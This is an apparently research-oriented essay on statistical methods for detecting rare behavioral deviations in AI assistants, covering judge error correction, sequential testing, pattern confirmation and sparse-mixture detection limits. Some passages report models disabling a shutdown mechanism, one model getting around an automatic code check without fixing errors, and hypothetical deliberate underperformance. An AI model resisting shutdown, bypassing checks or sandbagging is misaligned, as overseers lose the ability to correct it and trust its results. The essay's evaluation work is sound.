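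### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the evaluator knows how often the judge errs, she can work backward from the flags to the true rate. Write r for sensitivity, f for the false positive rate and q for the share of transcripts flagged. Flags come from real deviations and from clean transcripts, so

$$q = rp + f(1-p)$$

Solving for p gives an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

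$$p = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

In the example, q is 0.00109, and the formula returns the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. But it subtracts 1,000 expected false flags from 1,090 observed flags, so a small percentage error in the expected number causes a large percentage error in the difference.

| What the evaluator believes about the judge | Corrected rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| The true values | 1.0 |
| False positive rate 10% too low | 2.1 |
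| False positive rate 10% too high | −0.1 |
| Sensitivity 10% too low | 1.1 |
| Sensitivity 10% too high | 0.9 |

If the false positive rate is uncertain by 10%, her estimate of how often the assistant deviates could therefore be anywhere from zero to twice the true rate. The same uncertainty in sensitivity barely changes the estimate.

To learn the false positive rate that precisely, she would have to have people label about 100,000 clean transcripts. They would find around 100 false flags, with a standard deviation of 10. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance for the corrected rate that includes this uncertainty. In the notation used here, it is

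$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}{(r-f)^2}$$

where people have labeled m₀ clean transcripts and m₁ with a deviation. The three terms come from the sample itself, the estimate of the false positive rate and the estimate of sensitivity. With a million transcripts, 100,000 clean labels and 10 labeled deviations, the standard error is 1.2 in 10,000, which is more than the rate itself. About 89% of the variance comes from the second term. Having the judge label another ten million transcripts would do almost nothing, because that shrinks only the first term.

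All this labeling would also make little sense, because people who read transcripts without error would have an 80% chance of finding a real deviation in the first 16,000.

### Recent work on model judges

The correction works much better for common outcomes. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. If it accepts 30% of all answers, about 200 human labels are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. Some audits already report corrected rates. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, corrects its rates for the judge's errors and recalculates them on random resamples of both the test data and the human labels, so the margins of error include the uncertainty about the judge.

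Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, study a problem closer to safety testing, which is whether an imperfect judge can help show that a failure rate is below some limit. Their test uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's error rates, then a large set of judge labels to estimate the failure rate. It adjusts the cut-off to allow for uncertainty in the estimated error rates. They find that the test has much less power than an ideal version that uses the judge's exact error rates, and they call this difference the "Oracle Gap".

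Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when adding the judge beats using the human labels alone. Their simulations used a limit of 25%, where a good judge helps a lot. But with a limit of 2 in 10,000 and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the judge in the example fails the condition by more than a factor of ten. A judge with the same sensitivity would need a false positive rate below about 1 in 22,000 to help. This is only a rough guide, because they warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

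Reusing estimates of a judge's error rates reduces the need for expensive human labels. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased when the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates often change, however. The hijack detector described above flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases and 39% of harmless cases that were hard to tell from attacks, so its false positive rate depends on the proportion of each.

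*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one calibration for two models can produce a confident estimate that the better model is worse. This could happen on biology questions, where the judge Mistral Large was far better at assessing one model's answers than the other's. Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) for each model separately and distrusting the comparison if the values differ.

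That check is sensible for ordinary accuracy scores, but it isn't sensitive enough for a search for rare deviations. The judge in the example has a J of 0.899, far higher than any that Fiedler measured in biology or mathematics. If its false positive rate were 0.1% on one model and 0.11% on another, J would differ by 0.0001, too little to notice. But the second model would get 100 more false flags per million transcripts, which is more than the 90 flags from real deviations.

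### What reviewing every flag repairs

The evaluator can do much better by reading the flagged transcripts than by subtracting an estimated number of false flags. In a million transcripts, the judge will flag about 1,090. If the reviewers are reliable, they reject the 1,000 false flags and confirm the 90 real ones, so no false alarms remain in the count. A single confirmed deviation is then enough for detection again. To have an 80% chance of finding one, she needs about 18,000 transcripts, compared with 790,000 for the automated count, and only the 20 or so that the judge flags have to be read.

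Reviewers make mistakes too, particularly on cases that understandably misled the judge. Dobi and colleagues report that most false positives at Pinterest are borderline cases, close to what the policy forbids, and few are harmless. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of the false flags in the example, they would add 50 false cases to the 90 real ones. A precise written definition of the deviation helps more here than a larger sample.

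When the measured rate jumps, Pinterest's system labels the same items again and sends experts only the positives that most influence the estimate, before anyone accepts the change as real. The team starts applying the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example above, the false positive rate is 92% of the measured rate, far above that threshold.

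Reviewing the flagged transcripts can't recover the deviations that the judge missed. In the example, the judge missed 10, spread among almost 999,000 unflagged transcripts. Reviewers would have to read about 160,000 of those transcripts for an 80% chance of finding even one.

The problem is worse if the judge misses most deviations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language-model judge that monitored transaction agents in production and caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct for the misses in that case, because zero flags divided by any sensitivity is still zero. The paper concludes that the judge's 0% rate alone puts no limit on the true rate. If the judge had a reliable sensitivity of 20%, a reader could multiply the rule-of-three bound by five. But a judge that detects some patterns and always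 misses others has no single sensitivity, and no number of transcripts can bound the rate of a pattern it never detects.

Planting deviations and counting how many the judge finds takes less work. Kaur recommends a similar positive control for red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. The testers would run their procedure on a model known to have the capability and report how often the procedure succeeds. According to Kaur, labs routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate. If the judge finds 90 of 100 planted deviations, its sensitivity to that kind of deviation is between 82% and 95%. That is precise enough, because an error in sensitivity changes the estimated rate only in proportion. However, if the planted deviations are more obvious than real ones, the test will overestimate the judge's sensitivity.

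### Looking at the data as they arrive

The sample sizes so far assume that the evaluator chooses the number of observations in advance and tests the result once. In practice she sees flags arriving day by day and would like to stop early. If she calculates a new p-value every day and raises the alarm the first time it falls below 5%, her false alarm rate will be well above 5%, because each look, like each new attempt at a release test, is another opportunity for a false alarm. Ten tests on separate data would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Looks at one growing data set overlap, so the increase is smaller, but ten equally spaced looks still raise the false alarm rate of a standard two-sided test to about 19%, and further looks raise it more. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who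 watches the p-value continuously, with no limit on the sample, is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the *sequential probability ratio test*. The evaluator keeps track of how much better the raised rate explains the data than the baseline does. After n transcripts with k flags, this likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^k\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}$$

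When testing a rate of 2 in 10,000 against a baseline of 1 in 10,000, each flag doubles the likelihood ratio, and every 10,000 transcripts without a flag multiply it by 0.37. The tester stops and reports a raised rate if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 16 for the usual 5% false-positive rate (α) and 80% power (1 − β), or stops and accepts the baseline if it falls to β/(1 − α), about 0.21. Testing continues while the ratio is between these limits.

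By Wald's approximation, she needs an average of 44,000 transcripts if the rate is at the baseline and 49,000 if it has doubled, compared with 80,000 for a fixed sample. The average is lower because she can stop early when the evidence is clear. If no transcripts are flagged, for example, she can stop after about 15,600. An unlucky run can take longer than the fixed test, so she has to be able to go past 80,000 transcripts.

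The ratio also shows that a flag isn't always evidence of a problem. One flag in 20,000 transcripts gives a ratio of 0.27, which favors the baseline, because a doubled rate would produce four flags on average. Kaur makes the same point about benchmarks. One harmful output in 520 prompts favors a harm rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by about 7 to 1.

### Concluding that a capability is absent

The tests so far start from the assumption that all is well and look for evidence against it. For a dangerous capability, the opposite assumption can make more sense. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, ICML 2026) assume that the model succeeds at a rate of at least p₀ until the data show otherwise. The evaluator may call the capability absent at that threshold only if the observed number of successes, or fewer, would be unlikely at a rate of p₀. A false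 alarm in this setup means calling the capability absent when the model's success rate is in fact p₀ or higher.

Exact tests of whether a model's success rate is below a threshold avoid the normal approximation. With no successes, an exact test reduces to the rule of three, so showing that the rate is below 2 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 trials. But a model that succeeds at half that rate, and should pass, would have no successes in 15,000 trials only 22% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator needs about 98,000 trials and has to allow up to 12 successes. An evaluator who is worried about a noisy judge or occasional flukes should plan for the larger number.

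Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adapt Wald's test and find that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. When they apply their methods to published evaluations, they find that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability were statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The tests were too small to support those claims, though the models may still have lacked the capability. A small test can easily miss a rare behavior. By Kaur's figures, a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of passing StrongREJECT, a test set of 313 prompts, without a failure.

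### Tests that remain valid at any time

Wald's test requires the evaluator to follow its stopping rule, but newer methods let her stop whenever she likes. In effect, she starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the system is fine, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, no strategy makes money on average, and her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so she can reject the claim at $20 with a false alarm rate of no more than that. Statisticians call her running total an *e-process*. Wald's likelihood ratio is one example, and the 5% limit holds if she waits for it to reach 20 rather than 16.

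At a doubled rate, she would reach 20 after 80,000 to 90,000 transcripts on average. That is about as many as the fixed test needs, but she can look as often as she wants and continue if the result is unclear. However, she has to choose which rate to bet on. If she bets on 2 in 10,000 and the true rate is 1.5 in 10,000, her money grows so slowly that she needs about 750,000 transcripts. If the true rate is below about 1.44 in 10,000, her money shrinks on average, and she may never detect the increase.

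Methods that adjust the bet as data come in reduce this problem. Zhou and colleagues set each bet using the failure rate estimated from earlier observations. In their experiments, this generally had more power than a fixed bet. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) offers an anytime-valid test for whether behavior differs between two versions of a model, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the baseline beforehand. She can also set a tolerance so that trivial changes don't raise the alarm.

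Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor choose each test case based on the previous results. This makes an ordinary estimate of the failure rate unreliable, because the auditor is deliberately looking for failures. For this reason, Kaur counts a whole adaptive red-team campaign as a single trial, however many prompts it contains. An e-process avoids this problem because each bet only has to be fair given the results so far. With this method, the auditor learns whether the system performs below a set standard on some group of inputs, but not how often it fails overall.

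They test two opposing claims at once. One is that no sufficiently large group of inputs falls below the standard. The other is that the auditor's search will find a group that does within a given budget. Rejecting the second claim means that the model has passed this auditor's test, and how strong that evidence is depends on how good her search is. In their experiments, audits with a fixed plan often passed models that had a group below the standard.

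The paper reports that an audit can sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations, which is plausible for the failures it studied. In one experiment, a system that extracts social information from clinical notes agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category, against a standard of 83%. An auditor who tested only that category, with the right bet, would need about 17 observations on average to reach $20.

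This shortcut isn't available for rare deviations. An observation in the worst category increases the logarithm of the auditor's money by about 0.17 on average, compared with 0.00004 for a transcript from an assistant whose rate has risen from 1 to 2 in 10,000. Choosing cases well could make up the difference if the deviation were concentrated in a recognizable group of inputs, but Zhou and colleagues tested only for groups that make up at least 5% of all inputs. The group of inputs containing a trigger that appears once in 10,000 inputs is 500 times smaller, and the auditor can't learn where to search until she has seen the trigger fire at least once.

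## From a few deviations to a pattern

A deviation can occur more often than the baseline without being systematic, as in the diffuse assistant described earlier. With enough transcripts, an evaluator can show that its deviation rate of 1 in 10,000 is above a baseline of 1 in 100,000, but she will never find a kind of input that triggers the deviations.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an increase that the company noticed well before it found the pattern behind it. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which OpenAI didn't find especially alarming at the time. A few months later, the company noticed that the mentions were concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

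A handful of cases can also reveal a pattern when the rate isn't raised at all. Suppose the evaluator expects 5 false flags in 100,000 transcripts and gets exactly 5. The count tells her nothing. But suppose she had suspected the assistant's calendar tool beforehand, the tool appears in 1% of uses, and all five flagged transcripts contain it. If flags fell on uses at random, the probability of this would be

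$$0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$$

or 1 in 10 billion. In general, if a share s of uses has the feature, k random cases all have it with probability s^k.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, so five flags from one user in one afternoon count as one case. The share also has to come from the same traffic as the flags. The evaluator should read the transcripts before attributing the pattern to the assistant, because it may instead be a real pattern in the judge's mistakes when grading calendar output.

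### Features chosen afterwards

Usually the evaluator has no suspect in advance. She looks at the deviations, compares their language, length, topic, tools and time of day, and picks out whatever they share. If she has M candidate features, each present in a share s of uses, the probability that at least one of them appears in all k cases by chance is at most M times s^k. To keep this below 5%, she needs

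$$M s^k \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \ge \frac{\ln(M/0.05)}{\ln(1/s)}$$

| Candidate features | Feature in 50% of uses | Feature in 10% of uses | Feature in 1% of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (named in advance) | 5 cases | 2 cases | 1 case |
| 100 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 | 8 | 4 |

Searching more features requires few additional cases. For a feature present in 10% of uses, going from 100 candidate features to 10,000 raises the number of cases needed by only two. A common feature is much harder to establish because random cases often share it.

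A single exception weakens the evidence considerably. If five of six deviations share a feature present in 10% of uses, the bound for 10,000 candidate features rises from 0.01 to 0.55. The evaluator would need eight cases, with seven sharing the feature, to bring it back below 0.05. A rarer feature allows more exceptions. If four of six goblin mentions, each from a separate conversation, came from the Nerdy personality, this would happen by chance about once in 180,000 times, which is convincing even if the evaluator had checked 1,000 other features. A pattern spread thinly over many categories may fail this test in each of them. Methods that scan all the categories at once, such as higher criticism, are better suited to detecting it.

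Finding the cases takes the most effort. With ordinary sampling, finding k deviations that occur at rate p takes k/p observations on average, so finding six at a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 60,000. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of finding at least six needs about 79,000 observations.

### Rerunning the input that deviated

Once the evaluator has a single deviation, she can rerun the same input, which takes far fewer runs than waiting for five more deviations. If the input's elicitation probability is 0.5, the chance of seeing no deviation in 20 reruns is about one in a million. If the original deviation was a chance event at 1 in 10,000, the probability that it recurs at least once in those reruns is 1 − 0.9999^20, or about 0.2%. A repeat therefore favors the explanation that the deviation depends on the input by about 500 to 1. Even if she initially thought only one deviation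 in a hundred depended on its input, after a repeat she should be about 83% sure that this one does.

Failing to reproduce a deviation is weaker evidence than reproducing one. An input with an elicitation probability of 0.01 is a hundred times more likely to produce a deviation than the average use, yet 20 reruns of it would show no deviation 82% of the time. Twenty clean reruns only put an upper bound of 14% on the elicitation probability. The evaluator also has to leave the original deviation out of the count, since it is the reason she chose the input.

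Reruns show that the deviation depends on the input, but they don't identify the part of the input responsible. Changing one part and running both versions can. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this procedure. Their system samples 30 responses to each prompt, has a language model flag unexpected behavior, and then has an AI agent test possible explanations by editing the prompt, typically 5 to 15 times. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. If the names made no difference, a gap that large would occur about once in 100 billion comparisons, so the fact that the agent tried several edits barely weakens the evidence.

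A second agent repeated such experiments from a description of each edit and reproduced about 90% of the results. The descriptions did not fully specify the wording, so a behavior that is sensitive to exact phrasing could fail to reproduce.

Karvonen and colleagues set aside any behavior that appeared in fewer than 30% of responses, because sampling noise would make it too hard to study. That cutoff excludes rare deviations, which take many more reruns to test. If an edit has no effect, an evaluator may still see only clean reruns and wrongly conclude that it worked. To keep the probability of this mistake below 5%, she needs 5 reruns if the elicitation probability is 0.5, 29 if it is 0.1, and about 300 if it is 0.01.

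### Confirming a pattern on fresh data

The correction for M candidates works only if the evaluator knows M, and she rarely does. If she reads six transcripts side by side and notices that they all mention a relative, she can't list every other coincidence she would have noticed. M also grows quickly when combinations of features count as candidates, since 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs.

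She can avoid the problem by writing the suspected feature down and testing it on new data, so that M is 1. She can keep the test small by sampling only uses with the feature. Suppose the feature occurs in 10% of uses and accounts for every deviation, so that the rate among those uses is 1 in 1,000. In 3,000 new uses with the feature, she would expect 3 deviations, compared with 0.3 if the feature were irrelevant. If she requires at least two deviations, her false alarm rate is 3.7% and her power is 80%. The 3,000 new observations are a small addition to the 60,000 that suggested the pattern.

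Fresh data are just as important after a search for inputs that often make the model deviate. Suppose she runs 1,000 prompts 20 times each, and every prompt has an elicitation probability of 5%. On the worst prompt, the model will typically deviate in 5 of the 20 runs, an apparent rate of 25%. If she then removes a sentence from that prompt and runs it again, the rate will probably fall to around 5% because of regression to the mean, and she will credit the edit with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

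In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied which features of a situation lead models to take unsanctioned actions. Their first scenarios typically produced none, so they modified the scenarios until some appeared. They warn against adjusting a scenario in which the model faces replacement until it misbehaves, then removing the threat and taking the drop in misbehavior as proof that the threat mattered. Misbehavior would drop anyway, because the adjustments were chosen to produce it with the threat present. To reduce this bias, they tried each modification on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models. They think this makes their comparisons between features sounder, but they don't claim that the results carry over to more natural settings.

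### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, September 2025) attributes the worse answers to three separate faults in the systems that run the models. The first fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs.

| Service and period | Share of requests sent to the wrong servers |
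|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 at first, from August 5 | about 0.8% |
| Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31 | 16% |
| Sonnet 4 on Amazon Bedrock, at its peak from August 12 | 0.18% |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI, August 27 to September 16 | less than 0.0004% |

The other two faults date from late August. One occasionally made the models produce tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question. The other was a compiler bug that could drop the most probable next token from consideration. Anthropic doesn't report what share of requests either fault affected.

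The first fault was not especially rare. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a random sample of 375 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But Anthropic says that the early reports of the fault's effects were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. If 5% of correctly routed requests and all misrouted ones get disappointing answers, for example, the fault raises the share of disappointing answers only from 5% to about 5.8%.

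From August 25, the three faults overlapped. They produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints together looked like random degradation. When complaints from several faults are mixed, the feature shared by each fault's cases appears in a smaller fraction of the total. Suppose one complaint in ten came from a misrouted request, at a time when 0.8% of all requests were misrouted. Among 30 complaints, 3 would be misrouted, and a count at least that high would occur by chance about once in 560 times. That is good evidence for someone who already suspects the routing, but not for someone checking 10,000 features. With 10 misrouted among 100 complaints, the probability falls to about 1 in 100 million, which is good evidence in both cases.

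Such a comparison requires access to the conversations and a record of which server handled each one. Anthropic reports that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sharply increased the misrouting. Complaints spiked the same day, but staff didn't immediately connect the two.

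Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the company relied too much on noisy tests. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions with a normal score of 80%, for example, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. A misrouting rate of 0.8% would lower the expected score by only 0.64 points even if every misrouted answer were wrong, which is too small a drop to detect reliably. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where a routing error would also affect the evaluations.

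Some users had much stronger evidence than these averages provided. About 30% of those who used the programming assistant Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing was also "sticky", so once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups as well. If each message had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a conversation with 10 misrouted messages out of 20 would practically never occur. With sticky routing, such conversations were to be expected, while other users noticed nothing. An evaluation that sent single, unrelated requests would have measured the average share correctly but missed this concentration.

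The compiler bug also shows how rerunning an input can fail to reproduce a deviation. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The deviation was systematic, but it depended partly on factors outside the prompt.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from spring 2026. Three product changes each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. One change contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, so Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. An evaluator who reruns an input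 should therefore copy as much of the original setting as possible, including the software version, the conversation history and the state of any files.

### From pattern to cause

A confirmed pattern shows that the deviation depends on something connected with the shared feature, but not what that something is. In Anthropic's case in 2025, it was a set of software faults. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins because of their training. The company found that a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but goblin mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but used creature words more often than its predecessor, so treating the personality as the cause and removing it would not have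 eliminated the goblins.

A pattern can also make a model seem to be pursuing its own goal when its behavior may have another explanation. In one scenario by Järviniemi and colleagues, a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a hardware purchase, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned. Recent Claude models practically never failed to send it unless the scenario set up a conflict between the model's goals and those of the humans. But when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification, which may be a reasonable response to a tense situation.

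In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson consider editing the prompt or environment by far their most effective way of testing such explanations, but warn that it can be unclear what an edit has changed. A deviation can also have several causes at once. In one of their scenarios, the model Kimi K2.5 discovers that a company seeking investment sells its product for surveilling an ethnic minority, and in 65% of runs it adds a warning to the email for investors. Removing the ethical content lowered this rate to 35%. It fell to about 3% only when they also removed several other possible motives.

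*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists ten alarming behaviors that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, apparently to preserve themselves. The behavior disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The post selects its examples to make this point, so we can't use them to estimate how often alarming behavior is innocent.

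The post also describes a case where the evidence did point to a motive. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had to make a small change to some code, but an automatic check blocked the change because the code had many existing errors. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check without fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised others to leave the errors alone, but it never did. The researchers concluded that the model was in some sense lazy. They then let it choose a narrower review of its work, which would have hidden what it had done. It was no more likely to choose this review after getting around the check than after fixing the errors. The researchers saw no evidence of deliberate misalignment in this result, but noted that the model might have recognized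 the test.

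## When a small share of many scores deviates: the limit of detection

The tests so far reduce each transcript to a yes or a no. Many judges can instead give a graded score, such as a suspicion score, and a yes-or-no label discards most of the information in that score. Scores matter most for deviations that no reader can confirm from a single transcript. Suppose an assistant deliberately gives a weaker answer than it could in one use in 10,000. Each weak answer could be an ordinary lapse, but together they may produce more high suspicion scores than chance would.

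### The sparse-mixture problem

Suppose n transcripts each receive an independent score. If the assistant is sound, all the scores come from one distribution, F. If a share e of the transcripts deviates, the scores of those transcripts come from another distribution, G:

$$H_0: X_i \sim F \qquad\qquad H_1: X_i \sim (1-e)\,F + e\,G$$

The evaluator wants to know whether all the scores come from the same source or a few come from a different one. She doesn't know which transcripts might deviate, how many do, or how much their scores differ from the rest. Dobrushin studied an early version of this problem from radio detection, where at most one of many channels carries a signal.

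In the Gaussian version, sound transcripts have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Deviating transcripts have the same distribution, shifted up by μ. The theory writes the share and the shift in terms of the sample size:

$$e = n^{-b}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{2r\log n}$$

Here b measures how rare the deviations are, r measures how strong they are, and log is the natural logarithm. In a million transcripts, b is 1/2 if 1,000 deviate, 2/3 if 100 deviate, and 1 if only one does. The highest of n sound scores is roughly √(2 log n), which is 5.26 for a million. If r is below 1, a typical deviating transcript doesn't stand out, because it scores lower than the highest sound one.

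Detection is difficult when b is between 1/2 and 1. When b is below 1/2, so many transcripts deviate that even a modest shift noticeably raises the average score. Above 1/2, the average is nearly useless. For example, if a hundred transcripts out of a million shift by 3 standard deviations, the average score rises by only 0.0003 standard deviations, less than a third of its standard error.

### The detection boundary

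Ingster worked out how strong the deviations have to be for any test to detect them. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, restate his result and give a practical test, higher criticism, that reaches the same limit without knowing b or r. The smallest detectable strength is

$$r^*(b) = \begin{cases} b - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < b \le \tfrac34 \\ \left(1-\sqrt{1-b}\right)^2, & \tfrac34 < b < 1 \end{cases}$$

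This curve is the *detection boundary*. If r is above it, there is a test whose false alarm rate and probability of missing the deviations both tend to zero as n grows. If r is below it, the sum of those two probabilities tends to 1 for every test, which is no better than guessing without looking at the scores.

The formula follows from counting the scores above a cut-off. Write the cut-off as √(2q log n). Leaving out factors that grow more slowly than any power of n, about n^(1−q) sound scores exceed it, and chance makes that number vary by about n^((1−q)/2). About n^(1−b−(√q−√r)²) deviating scores exceed it as well. The count reveals the deviations if their number grows faster than the chance variation, which requires

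$$\frac{1+q}{2} - b - \left(\sqrt q - \sqrt r\right)^2 > 0$$

The left side is largest at q = 4r, where it equals r − (b − 1/2). This gives the first part of the formula.

Since q = 4r puts the cut-off at twice the shift, the best place to look is well above the typical deviating score. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts deviate, with a shift of 2.15. Deviating transcripts are most common around a score of 2.15, but sound ones outnumber them there by about 1,000 to 1. Around 4.3, both kinds are much rarer, but the ratio is only 10 to 1.

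The formula changes at b = 3/4 because raising the cut-off further no longer helps. When r reaches 1/4, twice the shift equals √(2 log n), and almost no sound scores lie above that point. A higher cut-off would lose deviating scores without removing more noise, so the best cut-off stays at √(2 log n). The condition then becomes (1 − b) > (1 − √r)², which gives the second part of the formula.

In a million transcripts, b = 3/4 corresponds to about 32 deviations. With fewer deviations, the evidence lies only in the most extreme scores, and in the large-sample theory a test that uses only the highest score does as well as any other. With more, the evidence is spread over many moderately high scores, and Donoho and Jin show that the highest-score test is then weaker than the best tests. The difference is small for 100 deviations, where the highest-score test needs a shift of 2.22 and the best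 tests need 2.15. For 1,000 deviations, the highest-score test needs a shift of 1.54, while the best tests in theory need a much smaller one.

### Knowing that deviations are present without knowing which they are

An evaluator may also want to identify the deviating transcripts, which is harder than detecting that some exist. Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, measure success by the expected number of mistakes, which is the number of deviating transcripts a method misses plus the number of sound ones it wrongly selects, on average.

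If r is below b, even the best method makes about as many mistakes as there are deviating transcripts. The evaluator could do equally well by selecting nothing. If r is above b, she can find most of them. To find all of them with no mistakes, she needs r above (1 + √(1−b))². For a million transcripts, the theory gives these minimum shifts, in standard deviations:

| Deviating transcripts | To detect that some exist | To pick out most | To pick out all |
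|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 2.15 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.4 |

The zero means that the required shift grows more slowly than √(log n), so it disappears on the scale the theory uses. A test still needs some shift to detect deviations.

Picking out all the deviating transcripts takes such a large shift because their lowest score has to exceed the highest sound score. With 100 deviating transcripts, the lowest score is about 3 standard deviations below their average, and the highest sound score is about 5.3 above zero, so the required shift is about 8.3. With fewer deviating transcripts, the lowest score is closer to the average, so the values in the last column fall.

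If the shift is between 2.15 and 4.3, the evaluator can in theory learn that deviations are present but can't tell which transcripts deviate. Suppose 100 transcripts have a shift of 3. About 18 scores will exceed 4.3, compared with 8.5 if the assistant were sound. That is reasonable evidence of a problem, but nearly half of those 18 transcripts are sound. The other 90 deviating transcripts score lower, and around a score of 3, sound transcripts outnumber deviating ones by about 110 to 1.

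The detection boundary assumes that the score is the only information available, so it is the relevant limit only if reading the transcripts can't show whether they deviate. If a reader can reliably recognize a deviation, the evaluator can have her read the highest-scoring transcripts. Even with a shift of only 2.15, about ten transcripts score above 4.3, and there is a 79% chance that at least one of them deviates. Without the scores, the reader would have to read about 16,000 transcripts to have the same chance of finding one.

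### When scores don't help

No scoring system can reveal deviations that aren't in the sample. If e is 0.1/n, the sample contains no deviating transcript 90% of the time, and the scores then have the same distribution as those of a sound assistant. So a test with a false alarm rate of 5% can't have power above 14%, however strongly a deviation would raise the score. Cai and Wu (2018) prove in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* that no choice of F and G allows reliable detection when b is above 1. To detect a deviation rate of one in a million, an evaluator with 10,000 transcripts needs more transcripts rather than a better judge.

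The theory also adds nothing if the judge only answers yes or no, with a yes flagging the transcript. The judge then flags sound transcripts at one rate and deviating transcripts at another, and a mixture of them at a rate between the two. A hundred transcripts that the judge always flags add as many flags on average as 200 that it flags half the time. All the evidence is in the total number of flags, so the counting tests described earlier apply.

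How much the evaluator loses by using labels instead of scores depends on the judge's cut-off. With 100 transcripts shifted by 3, a judge that flags every score above 2 catches about 84 of them. But it also flags about 22,750 sound transcripts, with a standard deviation of about 150, so the 84 can't be distinguished from chance variation. A judge that flags only scores above 4.3 catches about 10, against an average of 8.5 sound transcripts with a standard deviation of 2.9. The second judge misses nine deviations in ten but is far better for detecting that some exist. If the evaluator keeps the scores, she doesn't have to choose a cut-off before she knows which range of scores contains the evidence.

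### Other distributions

Real suspicion scores may not be normally distributed, and deviations may not all raise them by the same amount. Cai and Wu derive the boundary for general F and G, under some regularity conditions. Their result depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a given score is among deviating transcripts than among sound ones.

Consider a score so extreme that only a share n^(−s) of sound transcripts go beyond it, and write the likelihood ratio there as n^γ(s). If extreme scores at both ends are possible, γ(s) uses the end with the larger ratio. The rarest detectable deviations then have

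$$b^* = \frac12 + \max\left(0,\ \sup_{s\ge 0}\left\{\gamma(s) - s + \frac{\min(s,1)}{2}\right\}\right)$$

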